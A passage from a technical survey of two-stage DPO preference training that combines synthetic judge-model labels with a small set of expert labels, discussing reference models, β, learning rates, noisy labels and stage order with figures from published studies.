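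Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, prove an equivalent result for helpfulness and safety. Training on one and then the other reaches the same optimum as training on a weighted sum of both. The proof relies on the KL penalty that DPO uses, because only with that penalty do the two exponentials multiply. Because a sum is the same in either order, the order of training should not matter, and this held for most but not all of the models they trained. Varying the second β on a 7-billion-parameter model changed the balance between helpfulness and safety.

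Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The judge model gives A a reward of 0.1 and the others nothing, while the experts give B a reward of 0.2 and the others nothing. With β₁ = 0.1, the probabilities are:

| Training | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After the synthetic stage | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Then experts, new reference, β₂ = 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
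| Then experts, new reference, β₂ = 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Then experts, original reference, β₂ = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.07 |

The experts overturn the judge's favourite at β₂ = 0.1 but not at β₂ = 0.2. They rate A and C equally, yet the model that began 2.5 times as likely to write A as C ends up 6.8 times as likely. With a new reference, the model keeps what it learned from the judge wherever the experts are indifferent. This is useful if the model learned something from the synthetic pairs that the experts had no reason to reward, such as keeping to a client's profile. But if the judge preferred A only for its bulleted lists, the model keeps that preference too, unless the experts actively mark lists down.

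### Shared preferences count twice

If both sources have the same reward r and both stages use the same β, the exponent is 2r/β, the same as in a single stage with β/2. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves the general case for reinforcement learning, that K exact rounds on one reward, with a new reference each round, are equivalent to a single round at β/K. If the experts in the example had shared the judge's mild preference for A, A's probability would have risen from 0.50 to 0.73 after the first stage and to 0.88 after the second.

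Two estimates of the same quality ought to be averaged, and staged training adds them. One can rewrite the sum as an average in which the experts' share is β₁/(β₁ + β₂), applied at an effective β given by

$$\frac{1}{\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}} = \frac{1}{\beta_1} + \frac{1}{\beta_2}$$

Two stages at 0.1 therefore weigh the sources equally but hold the model to π₀ only as firmly as one stage at 0.05 would. Even if the team wanted those relative weights, the model will have moved further from π₀ than either setting suggests. This amplifies shared biases most. If the experts and the judge both give lists a bonus of 0.2, two stages at 0.1 multiply the odds of a list by about 55, while one stage multiplies them by about 7.4.

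Replacing the reference with the first-stage model resets every log-ratio margin to 0, so at first a pair that the model already ranks correctly affects the gradient as strongly as one it ranks wrongly. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which trains image-reading models on progressively harder pairs, treats this reset as an advantage because a distant reference would hold back the later stages. But if the distance penalty starts from zero at every stage, nothing limits the total distance from the SFT model.

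### Keeping the original reference

A team can instead start stage two from π₁ and keep π₀ as the reference. The ideal optimum is then

$$\pi_2(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r_{\mathrm{exp}}(x,y)/\beta_2\big)$$

The second stage drops the synthetic reward and uses stage one only as the starting point for training. This avoids double counting but discards any information that only the judge's labels provided. It also means that, at the start, training gives more weight to pairs where the experts contradict the synthetic labels. At β = 0.1, an expert pair that stage one has already pushed 10 units in the right direction begins with a weight of 0.27, while one pushed 10 units in the wrong direction begins with 0.73.

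There are options in between. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, add a term to the second-stage loss to protect what the model learned first:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta m_2 - \alpha\beta m_1\big)$$

Here m₁ is the margin the pair gained in stage one, m₂ is what it has gained since, and α is a positive number that sets how strongly the first reward is protected. With the same β in both stages, the optimum is π₀·exp(((1+α)r₁ + r₂)/β), so the first reward counts more than it would in plain sequential DPO. That suits helpfulness and harmlessness, since both should be retained. It would work badly for synthetic labels if the experts are meant to correct them, because the extra term reduces the weight of the pairs where the second source contradicts the first. Setting α to −1 gives the loss with the original reference, and a value between −1 and 0 would keep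 part of the synthetic reward, though Lou and colleagues consider only positive values.

In tests on Llama 2, the protected version beat plain sequential DPO in 78% to 82% of comparisons on helpfulness. On harmlessness, it won only about 41% with the 7-billion-parameter model and 54% to 58% with the 13-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, then, the term shifted the balance from harmlessness towards helpfulness.

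### Pooled training

The simplest alternative is to put all the pairs into one dataset and run DPO once. This fits a single reward to the combined labels, weighting each source by the number of pairs it supplies. With Eeyore's 1,933 synthetic and 250 expert pairs, the experts' labels would get 11.5% of the weight. In the example, the judge prefers A to B 52.5% of the time and the experts do so 45.0% of the time. The weighted average is 51.6%, and the pooled model ends at (0.68, 0.21, 0.11), hardly different from training on the judge alone. To weight the two sources equally, the team would have to count each expert pair nearly eight times.

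This arithmetic assumes that both sources label the same kind of comparison. In Eeyore they mostly didn't, since the synthetic pairs contrasted faithful with unfaithful replies and the experts chose between two replies to the same profile. When the synthetic pairs have no bearing on a quality, they don't counteract the experts' preferences about it, even if the expert set is small and both sets are pooled in one training run.

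Lou and colleagues also compared their method with pooled DPO, and their method won between 55% and 87% of comparisons. But the pooled run was a weak baseline because its labels put harmlessness first and were random whenever both responses were harmless, which discarded usable information about helpfulness.

### Why real training departs from the formula

The closed form depends on the expert reward for every response to every prompt. A few hundred expert pairs give information about that reward only for the responses they compare, so the model has to generalise to the rest. Wachi and colleagues bound the resulting shortfall, assuming that rewards are a linear function of fixed features of the text. The bound grows exponentially with the error in the estimated rewards divided by β, so a poorly estimated reward is most dangerous when β is small.

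Training is also short, since one pass through 250 pairs at a batch size of 32 takes only eight updates. With so few steps, the starting point can matter more than the reference. According to the formula, keeping π₀ as the reference erases the synthetic stage, but eight small updates probably won't erase it, and the two choices of reference may give more similar models than the table suggests. With long training, by contrast, the loss on a pair with one label never stops falling, so there is no finite optimum to stop at and β only controls how fast the gradient shrinks.

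The largest gap concerns responses that no pair covers. If the experts compare only A with B, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of those two responses' probabilities, which the formula sets at 0.36 to 0.59. A model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90 has almost the same ratio and so almost the same loss, though it nearly always writes C, which nobody preferred. Real runs do drift this way. Lambert notes that when both responses in a pair lose probability, it may go to text outside the training data, though how much this matters in practice is not well known.

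### How much the model forgets

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) measures how a second DPO stage affects what the model learned in the first. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one objective and then another, using the stage-one model as the reference for the second stage. They did this in both orders for four pairs of objectives. After each stage, they scored held-out preference pairs for both objectives against the original model. Accuracy is the share of preference pairs on which training has moved the model towards the chosen response, so 50% means no net learning.

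Their figures also allow a check on the formula, which the paper does not make. If rewards simply add, the second objective should change the first one's reward margin by the same amount whether training starts from the stage-one model or from the base model. Because the study ran both orders, it has both numbers:

| Dataset and order | Accuracy on first objective, before → after stage two | Change in its margin | Change when the second objective is trained alone |
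|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, helpful | 67.0% → 61.4% | −0.218 | −0.362 |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, harmless | 66.1% → 55.4% | −0.503 | −0.508 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, coherence | 86.1% → 80.1% | −0.273 | −0.363 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, verbosity | 66.0% → 57.0% | −0.205 | −0.005 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, helpful | 95.6% → 95.9% | +2.859 | +1.318 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, harmless | 67.3% → 57.4% | +0.608 | +0.761 |
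| UltraFeedback: instructions, honesty | 85.1% → 87.8% | +6.919 | +6.152 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, instructions | 82.4% → 84.1% | +7.783 | +7.471 |

The last two columns agree in direction every time and are within a quarter of each other in five of the eight runs. This is closer than one might expect from a formula that assumes ideal training. Much of what looks like forgetting is the effect that training on the second objective alone has on the first objective's pairs, added to the effect of the first stage. The formula fails in the fourth row, where verbosity training by itself left coherence unchanged but clearly damaged it once the model had learned coherence. Something else caused that damage, perhaps the fragility of a preference learned in under 60 steps.

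The mean margin can hide losses on individual pairs. In the sixth row, it rose while accuracy fell by ten points, so a minority of pairs must have gained a lot while many others got worse. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, only 39% of the helpfulness pairs improved, and the pairs that the model had ranked most confidently lost the most.

Synthetic and expert labels usually aim at the same quality, so most of these pairings are harsher than a typical two-stage pipeline. UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI feedback, is probably the closest match, and it clearly shows double counting. Its second stage trained for honesty, which largely overlaps with instruction-following, the first stage's preference. This nearly doubled the margin for instruction-following, from 8.2 to 15.1, but raised accuracy by less than three points. The model moved much further from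 its base without getting much better at ranking.

Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether the two stages push the weights in opposite directions. The gradients of the two objectives were almost exactly at right angles in every run, which they cautiously interpret as evidence against direct conflict. But the gradients were also nearly at right angles for UltraFeedback, where each objective clearly helped the other, so the measure may be insensitive.

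Results can be much worse with longer sequences of preferences. In *STAGE*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 15 preferences. One baseline, adapted from the method of Lou and colleagues, trained on the preferences in sequence. With this baseline, the average score of a small Qwen model over 16 benchmark measures fell from 32.8 to 6.6, and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 52.4 to 23.1. On several classification tasks the Qwen model dropped from about 50% to under 10%, which looks more like a failure to give usable answers than the forgetting of a preference. These were single runs of an adapted method, and Tong and colleagues did not measure forgetting for each preference. Their own method, which keeps every earlier preference in the reward as it adds new ones, raised both averages by more than 10 points.

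### Replacing the reference within one source

Several methods replace the reference model while keeping the same source of labels. In the ideal case, this only counts the same reward repeatedly, so it should have the same effect as using a smaller β.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *sDPO*, split their preference data in two and used the model trained on the first part as the reference for training on the second. Their 10.7-billion-parameter model averaged 74.31 on four standard benchmarks, against 72.67 for a single run on all the data. But the split put an easier dataset first. When they divided the same data at random, the score was 72.56, so the new reference alone brought no benefit. They also tried starting the second stage from the SFT model while using the first-stage model as the reference. The loss began much higher, because on many pairs the reference already preferred the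 chosen response more strongly than the SFT model did, and they dropped the idea. *Pre-DPO* (2025) uses that arrangement, training on the same data twice, because it gives more weight to pairs that the first run learned and less to those that conflict with it.

Replacing the reference more often has given better results. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) either copied the current model into the reference at fixed intervals or blended it in at every step, with a weight of 60% or 80% in the main comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of a fixed competitor, the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama 3 base model rose from 18.2% with ordinary DPO to about 27% with either method. Results on smaller Pythia models were mixed. One of them, trained with blending, won 35.0% of dialogue comparisons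 against ordinary DPO and lost 40.6%, and the rest were ties. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* cites M-DPO, another method that did better with a moving reference.

Gorbatovski and colleagues found that lowering β did not have the same effect as moving the reference. At an equal distance from the SFT model, the versions with a moving reference scored higher, which the closed form cannot explain. They hypothesise that the loss flattens as margins grow, leaving little gradient to correct a model that has begun to lower the probability of both responses, and that a new reference restores the curvature. In a toy problem, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, and the moving reference reduced this. A fresh reference in stage two may therefore help optimisation even though it double-counts.

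A second stage can also reinforce the first stage's mistakes. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, replacing the reference model each round and flipping a fixed share of the labels at random. With clean labels, the win rate over the SFT model rose from 58.2% to 62.0% to 63.9%. With 10% of labels flipped, it reached 61.5% in round two, then fell to 59.7%. With 70% flipped, it fell from 49.2% to 42.8%. A judge model's errors are systematic, so on any quality where it tends to prefer the worse response, most of its labels are wrong, as in the 70% case.

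Fu and Xue did better with a reference that averaged the weights of the models from all rounds so far, in learned proportions. At 10% noise, the third round then reached 68.4%. Averaging also helped with clean labels (70.8% against 63.9%), so noise can't be the only reason it works. In a two-stage pipeline, the equivalent would be a reference partway between the SFT model and the synthetic-stage model. If its log-probabilities lay halfway between theirs, the ideal optimum would contain half of r_syn/β₁ and all of r_exp/β₂. Averaging weights only approximates this, but it would let a team keep only part of what the judge taught.

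## Choosing β, learning rate and epochs for each stage

When the expert stage lasts only a few dozen updates, the learning rate and the number of updates may decide how much the experts change the model, more than β does. In the two-stage formula, the experts' reward counts β₁/β₂ times as much as the judge model's, but the formula applies to training that has reached its optimum, and such a short stage stops long before that. Until then, β mainly affects the size of the updates, and the usual optimisers cancel most of that effect.

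### Two effects of β on the gradient

For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\nabla_\theta m$$

β appears twice. The β in front scales the whole update. At the start of a stage with a new reference, the gradient is β/2 times the gradient of the margin, so β = 0.5 pushes five times as hard as β = 0.1. The β inside σ determines when a pair stops counting. The weight σ(−βm) falls to 0.1 at a margin of about 22 when β is 0.1, but at about 4.4 when β is 0.5. Multiplying the two gives the total force on a pair:

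| Log-ratio margin m | Force at β = 0.1 | Force at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 22 | 0.010 | 0.00001 |

The larger β moves the model faster until the margin reaches about 5, and slows it after that. A team that raises β as a precaution when training on a small expert set could therefore move the model faster, if the optimiser applies the gradient unchanged and the stage ends early.

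Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured the effect of β under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes each weight by the learning rate times its gradient. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the HelpSteer3 preference data at values of β from 0.0005 to 0.01. The first gradients were proportional to β to within about 2%. At the smallest β the model barely moved from the reference, although a smaller β is usually expected to let it move further. The final KL divergence from the reference peaked at 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and was 0.54 at β = 0.01.

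Kruzhilov explains the peak with a threshold τ, below which the force on a pair is too weak to matter. Setting βσ(−βm) equal to τ gives the margin at which training effectively stops:

$$m^{*} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau$$

The effect of β depends on τ, which stands for everything that ends a run, including gradient noise, a decaying learning rate and the limit on the number of steps. If β is below 2τ, the model stays at its reference. The margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ and shrinks beyond that. In the HelpSteer3 runs, τ was about 0.0006, so the margin was largest near β = 0.003, far below the values most projects use. A shorter run should have a larger τ, and so its margin should peak at a larger β. With SGD and a few dozen updates, lowering β could reduce the experts' influence, although the formula for the optimum implies the opposite.

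The loss does not show this, because it depends only on the product βm. Kruzhilov ran SGD on the UltraFeedback dataset with β = 0.01, and again with β doubled and the learning rate halved. The validation losses were nearly identical, but the KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3 and the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 points. To compare values of β, a team should use the log-ratio margin or the KL divergence, or compute every run's validation loss at the same β, as Kruzhilov did.

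### What Adam cancels

Few teams train language models with plain SGD. Most use Adam or its variant AdamW, which keep a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divide the first by the square root of the second. If the gradient is βh, where h is everything except the β in front, the step at learning rate η is

$$\Delta\theta = -\,\eta\,\frac{\overline{h}}{\sqrt{\overline{h^2}}+\varepsilon/\beta}$$

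with bars for the running averages. β is now only in the last term, with ε, a constant that prevents division by zero and is 10⁻⁸ by default in the PyTorch library. From the logs of two training runs, Kruzhilov estimated the value of β at which this term halves the step. At the start of training it was about 10⁻⁵ for one model and below 10⁻⁶ for the other, and it fell further as gradients grew. Typical settings, from 0.01 to 0.2, are about a thousand times higher or more. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of a gradient, and a larger ε both raise the threshold, but they would have to raise it a great deal to matter at these settings.

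The cancellation has two further conditions. First, all pairs must have the same β, because Adam removes only a factor that all the gradients share. Methods that vary β during a run still change which pairs count most. Second, Adam's running averages must start from zero at the beginning of the stage. At a common default setting, the average of squared gradients covers about the last thousand updates. If a team carries the optimiser's state over from the synthetic stage, the old gradients largely set the step size for a short expert stage, and changing β between the stages has nearly its full effect.

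β also affects when a pair stops contributing to the gradient, and Adam can weaken this effect but does not remove it. If the contributions of all the pairs shrink together, Adam gradually scales the gradient back up. This may partly explain how LLaMA-Clinic's log-ratio margins could reach 120 at β = 0.1, where a pair's weight is about six in a million.

### How far a short expert stage can move

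In Eeyore, Liu and colleagues trained the synthetic stage on 1,933 pairs with a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 5e-7, which gives about 242 updates. They don't report a separate batch size or learning rate for the expert stage. If the batch size stayed the same, the 250 expert pairs gave only about 31 updates.

An Adam step usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate, and by less when successive gradients offset each other. At a constant rate of 5e-7, the synthetic stage could move any one weight by up to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and the expert stage by up to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, an eighth as much. Neither estimate depends on β. These are calculations, not measurements of Eeyore, and they assume that the optimiser started afresh, that all the expert pairs had the same β, and that margins stayed small enough to keep σ(−βm) near a half.

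The last assumption is plausible at such a low learning rate. LLaMA-Clinic's average margin at 5e-7 was only 2.5. At that margin a pair's weight is 0.44, and halving β would have raised it only to 0.47. So although halving β₂ doubles the experts' influence in the closed form, it would have changed almost nothing here, whereas a tenfold higher learning rate produced the margin of 120.

Choosing β and the learning rate separately is risky. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tuned them separately for a small model that had to recognise paraphrases. It first fixed β at 0.2 and found that 5e-6 was the best learning rate, then varied β at that rate and found that 0.2 was best. The differences were modest, and the procedure favours 0.2 because the learning rate was chosen for that β.

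*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) has a better design: for each β from 0.001 to 0.1, the researchers tried several learning rates on UltraFeedback and kept the best one before comparing quality with KL divergence. With DPO on Llama models, they left out 3e-7 because results had steadily worsened as the rate fell from 1e-6 to 5e-7. UltraFeedback has about 60,000 pairs, so if 5e-7 was already on the low side there, it may well be too low for a single pass through 250 pairs.

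### Close pairs and wide pairs

The best β also depends on how different the two responses are. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's HH dataset, about 170,000 dialogues in which people chose between two responses that are often of similar quality. They made a second dataset with a wider gap by replacing the rejected responses with text from a 2.8-billion-parameter SFT model. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with the chosen responses in the test data. When the 1.4-billion-parameter model was trained on the close pairs, its win rate was 42% at β = 0.1 and 33% at β = 0.5, but a larger β helped when training on the wide pairs.

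Wu and colleagues reason that close pairs are informative and should produce strong updates, while a model soon overfits to pairs with an obvious difference. Alternatively, DPO could have learned to recognise the style of the single model that wrote all the rejected responses in the wide dataset, as it probably did with Gemini's notes in LLaMA-Clinic. A larger β would limit this damage too. If that is the explanation, the finding applies to LLaMA-Clinic's synthetic stage but less clearly to Eeyore's, where the same model wrote both responses.

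β-DPO adjusts β for every batch:

$$\beta_{\mathrm{batch}} = \beta_0\big[1+\alpha(\overline{M}-M_0)\big]$$

Here M is a pair's reward margin, which is β₀ times its log-ratio margin. The bar marks the batch average, M₀ is a running average over earlier batches, β₀ is usually 0.1, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. The method also filters out a fifth of each batch, using a random draw that is more likely to keep pairs with typical margins. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, adjusting β and filtering together raised the win rate from 51.5% to 57.1%. Adjusting β alone gave 55.2%, and filtering alone gave 53.4%. With the smallest model, filtering contributed most of the gain.

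With 40% wide pairs in the data, applying the same formula to individual pairs gave a win rate of 16.8%, compared with 29.2% for ordinary DPO and 34.9% with β set by batch. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor result to outliers, whose β becomes extreme. If M is more than 1/α below M₀, β becomes negative and the loss rewards the model for preferring the rejected response. M can fall that low for a single pair but seldom will when averaged over 64.

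In *Margin Adaptive DPO*, Rho (2025) raises the same objection to the batch version and adds that one β is a poor compromise for a batch that mixes close and wide pairs. Rho instead keeps β fixed and trains a reward model on the pairs, then gives the loss more weight on pairs whose two responses get similar rewards and less on pairs whose rewards are far apart. On summaries of Reddit posts, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat β-DPO by about 5% at standard sampling temperatures. In an expert stage, however, the reward model would have only the same few hundred pairs to learn from.

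### Disagreement over which pairs need a larger β

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) returns to setting β pair by pair. During training, the method mixes the outputs of the current and reference models to estimate whether a slightly larger or smaller β would separate the two responses better, so the test needs no extra training run. If a larger β would help, the method divides β by 1 − ε for that pair, and if a smaller one would, it divides β by 1 + ε, where ε here is the chosen size of the adjustment. On average, pairs that received a larger β had smaller margins, meaning the model was less certain about them, whereas β-DPO gives a larger β to pairs with larger margins.

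Both methods nevertheless beat ordinary DPO. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 40.3% for DPO, 43.4% for β-DPO and 46.4% for the method of Lee and colleagues, who took the first two figures from other papers. The comparison supports adjusting β for each pair, but doesn't show which pairs should get a higher β.

In *SP^2DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set a β for each preference pair before training. Three language models rated the size of the quality difference in each of 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs and their confidence that the label was right. He and colleagues multiplied the two ratings to get a score between 0 and 1, then mapped it to a β between 0.03 and 0.3. Pairs with large differences and confident ratings got a larger β, as in β-DPO. Wu and colleagues raised β on such pairs to restrain the update, whereas He and colleagues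 raised it to strengthen the update.

The gradient formula explains much of this confusion. A larger β pushes harder on a pair with a small margin, but less hard on one whose margin is already large. In a short expert stage most margins are still small, so He and colleagues' reading is more relevant. They prove that giving a pair its own β is not equivalent to multiplying its loss by a fixed weight. But the two are almost the same near a margin of 0, where a pair with a β of 0.3 is pushed ten times as hard as one with a β of 0.03. For a few hundred expert labels, a per-pair β is in practice a way to make confident labels count more. A team could ask the experts how confident they are.

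The gains from this were small. Compared with ordinary DPO using the best of three β values (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5), the best version raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.1 points on one model and 0.1 on another, and lowered it by 0.6 and 1.3 on the other two. These figures overstate the method's benefit, because He and colleagues picked the best version by its test score. The version that averaged all the raters, which a team could choose in advance, did slightly worse than tuned DPO on all three models tested, but it avoids a separate search for β on each model.

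### Noisy labels and poor reference models

Expert sets are noisy as well as small. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), much the same team that developed β-DPO, found that whether β can help against noise depends on where the noise is.

They first made the reference model worse without changing the preference pairs. For a GPT-2 model that wrote film reviews, they added low-quality text to the SFT data. When all of that data was poor, β = 0.01 worked better than β = 0.1. On the HH dialogues, the best β also fell as they put more of the rejected responses into the SFT data. A lower β makes sense here because there is less reason to stay close to a bad model.

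They then left the SFT data unchanged and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in some pairs. With 40% of the pairs swapped, performance dropped sharply, and lowering β did not restore it.

Randomly swapping preference labels shrinks the apparent reward gaps. With 40% swapped, a small gap looks only a fifth as large as it is. The optimal margin is the gap divided by β, so dividing β by five would restore the average margin, but it would also multiply the random errors in the estimated gaps by five. Undoing that increase would take about 25 times as many labels, which is more than a team with 250 expert pairs can collect.

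The remedy that Wu and colleagues propose is a different loss, Dr. DPO, with an extra parameter β′:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Dr.\,DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{\log\sigma(\beta m)}{\beta'}\Big)\Big]$$

where 𝔼 is an average over the pairs. At the default, β′ = 1, the expression reduces to the negative logarithm of the average of σ(βm), the probability that the model gives to each label. Ordinary DPO averages the logarithms instead, so one badly ranked pair can add a very large loss. In an average of probabilities, the same pair can do no worse than contribute a zero. A smaller β′ discounts ill-fitting pairs more heavily, and a very large one brings back ordinary DPO.

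With 40% of the HH labels swapped, Dr. DPO raised a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model's accuracy on held-out pairs from 55.2% to 58.8%, and its win rate from 49.0% to 61.7%. The 61.7% win rate is odd, because Dr. DPO reached only 56.7% with the original labels, and corrupting the labels should not improve the model. Accuracy was higher with the original labels (66.2%), as expected, so it is probably the better guide.

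A drawback of Dr. DPO in an expert stage is that it treats pairs the model cannot fit as likely mistakes, although a team pays experts mainly for the cases the model gets wrong. If the original SFT model is still the reference, pairs that contradict the synthetic labels can start with negative margins, and Dr. DPO will down-weight them from the first update. If the stage-one model is the new reference, all margins start at 0 and the down-weighting begins only as the margins diverge during training. Dr. DPO suits random labelling errors better than the kind of disagreement Jafari and colleagues found among psychiatrists, where each rater's labels were consistent with a different clinical outlook.

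### Published settings

Published runs cluster around β = 0.1, though their learning rates differ by a factor of ten:

| Run | Preference pairs | β | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eeyore, synthetic stage | 1,933 | 0.1 | Learning rate 5e-7, batch size 8, one epoch |
| Eeyore, expert stage | 250 | 0.1 | One epoch |
| LLaMA-Clinic, synthetic stage | About 1,358 per round | 0.1 | Learning rate 5e-6, three rounds of one epoch |
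| LLaMA-Clinic, physician stage | From 294 prompts | Setup similar to the synthetic stage | Two rounds of three epochs |
| β-DPO, Wu and colleagues | About 170,000 dialogues | 0.1, adjusted by batch | Batch size 64, one epoch |
| SP²DPO, He and colleagues | 59,960 | 0.03 to 0.3, set by pair | β fixed before training |
| Paraphrase study, *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* | About 283,000 | 0.2 | Learning rate 5e-6 |

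Many projects adopt a β of 0.1 from earlier work, so its prevalence is weak evidence that it is the best value. Evidence from a small sweep can also be weak. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) trained a Mistral model on nursing notes about heart failure with β at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The researchers preferred 0.05 based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. But the differences among the three scores were tiny: 14.20, 13.98 and 14.12, each with a standard deviation of about 2.9. Only the run at 0.05 was significantly better than the SFT baseline after correction for multiple tests, but that doesn't establish that it was better than the other two runs.

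Values of β from other methods aren't comparable with those in this table. SimPO, a variant of DPO, has no reference model and uses the average log-probability per token instead of the total. For two responses of 200 tokens each, a SimPO β of 20 multiplies a difference in log-probability by as much as a DPO β of 0.1. SimPO also subtracts a target margin. In IPO, another variant, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1/(2β), and Kruzhilov points out that IPO's first gradient is proportional to 1/β, so lowering β makes the first updates larger.

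### Separate settings for the two stages

The findings on β conflict when applied to two stages. Synthetic pairs with exaggerated contrasts resemble the wide pairs in β-DPO, which suggests a larger β₁. Experts who choose between two samples from one model produce closer pairs, which suggests a smaller β₂. The closed form also suggests a smaller β₂ if the expert preferences are meant to prevail. But if the synthetic stage worked, the expert stage has a better reference model, which favours a larger β₂ by the logic of Dr. DPO. Errors in a small set of expert labels also favour a larger β₂, because a small β magnifies them.

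These suggestions were not tested in either of the two expert pipelines, and Liu and colleagues list the settings they could not explore among their study's limitations. In the closest test, Wachi and colleagues varied the second β and showed that it can matter when training is long enough. However, their two stages had different aims, helpfulness and safety, rather than different sources of labels for the same aim.

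For a short expert stage with Adam, it seems sensible to leave β at 0.1 and vary the learning rate first, for example over 5e-7, 1.5e-6 and 5e-6. If the average margin stays below about 5, other values of β in the usual range up to 0.1 will give almost the same model. If the margin goes well beyond 10, β has begun to affect which pairs influence training, and it is worth comparing a few values. It is also easier to limit the influence of noisy labels with fewer updates or a lower learning rate than with a larger β, which in a short run may have no effect or increase that influence.

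### Overfitting to a few hundred labels

Raising the learning rate or repeating the expert pairs gives the experts more influence but also makes the model more likely to memorise their labels. With one label per pair, as in Eeyore's expert set, the loss puts no limit on the margins. The risk was greater in LLaMA-Clinic's physician stage, which made three passes per round. The second and third passes fit the same choices more closely without adding information about what physicians want. IPO limits the margin by setting a fixed target, which is 5 at β = 0.1, though Rho argues that a single target for all pairs can be too conservative.

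Accuracy on the training pairs doesn't reveal this, so a team needs to test on expert pairs that the model has not seen, and with only 250 in total it can't set many aside. If it holds out 50 and the model ranks 70% of them correctly, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points, too large to distinguish most settings. Cross-validation reduces the standard error to about 3 points by using all 250 pairs as test data. The team divides the pairs into five parts and trains five times, each time leaving out a different part and testing the model on it. At a batch size of 8, each run takes 25 updates, so trying three learning rates takes 375 updates, about one and a half times as many as Eeyore's synthetic stage.

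Pairs from the same conversation share a profile and an expert, so if some are in the training set and others in the test set, the model can score well by learning that expert's taste. With ten experts, the team could divide the pairs into five parts, each holding all the pairs from two experts. The test would then measure whether what the model learned from eight experts also holds for the other two.

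## The order of the stages

Eeyore and LLaMA-Clinic both put the synthetic stage first, and neither team tried the reverse. According to the ideal formula, the order doesn't matter as long as each stage uses the previous stage's model as its reference. Any reason to prefer one order must therefore come from something the formula leaves out, such as which responses the experts see, or how much of a short stage's effect remains after a longer one.

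### Synthetic preferences first

If experts start work after the synthetic stage, their pairs are on-policy, and some evidence suggests that this matters. *AIPO* (2024) compared several ways of building synthetic pairs for DPO, labelled with the public ranking model PairRM, and got the best results from responses that the current model had written. Those labels were synthetic, but the benefit came from the responses, so it should extend to expert labels.

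If a team already has expert labels, training on them last brings no on-policy benefit, because the synthetic stage moves the model further from the responses those labels compare. The on-policy argument therefore favours using existing expert labels first.

Another argument is that the synthetic stage removes crude faults, so experts can spend their time on subtler ones. This works if the judge model is roughly right. In the earlier example with three possible responses, the experts favour B, which the SFT model writes 30% of the time. After training on a judge that favours A, the model writes B only 16% of the time. If the experts compare two random samples, B is paired with a different response in 42% of comparisons from the SFT model but only 27% from the later one. If the judge had favoured B as mildly as it favoured A, the share would have risen to 50%. The synthetic stage therefore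 makes the experts' work more productive where the judge agrees with them, but makes their preferred response rarer where it disagrees, which is where the team most needs their input.

The final argument for training on expert data last is that no later stage can overwrite the experts' preferences. When each stage is trained to its optimum, this matters only if the second stage keeps the original SFT model as its reference. With a moving reference, the last stage has an advantage only because real training stops before the optimum. In the two-objective runs by Bhandari and colleagues, a second stage hurt the first in some pairings and helped it in others, which suggests that this advantage is real but uneven.

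The relative length of the stages probably matters more. Eeyore's expert stage was probably about an eighth as long as its synthetic stage, so the experts made a small correction to a nearly finished model. In the reverse order, the much longer synthetic stage would have come last, and its labels would not have taken the experts' preferences into account.

### Expert preferences first, as a seed

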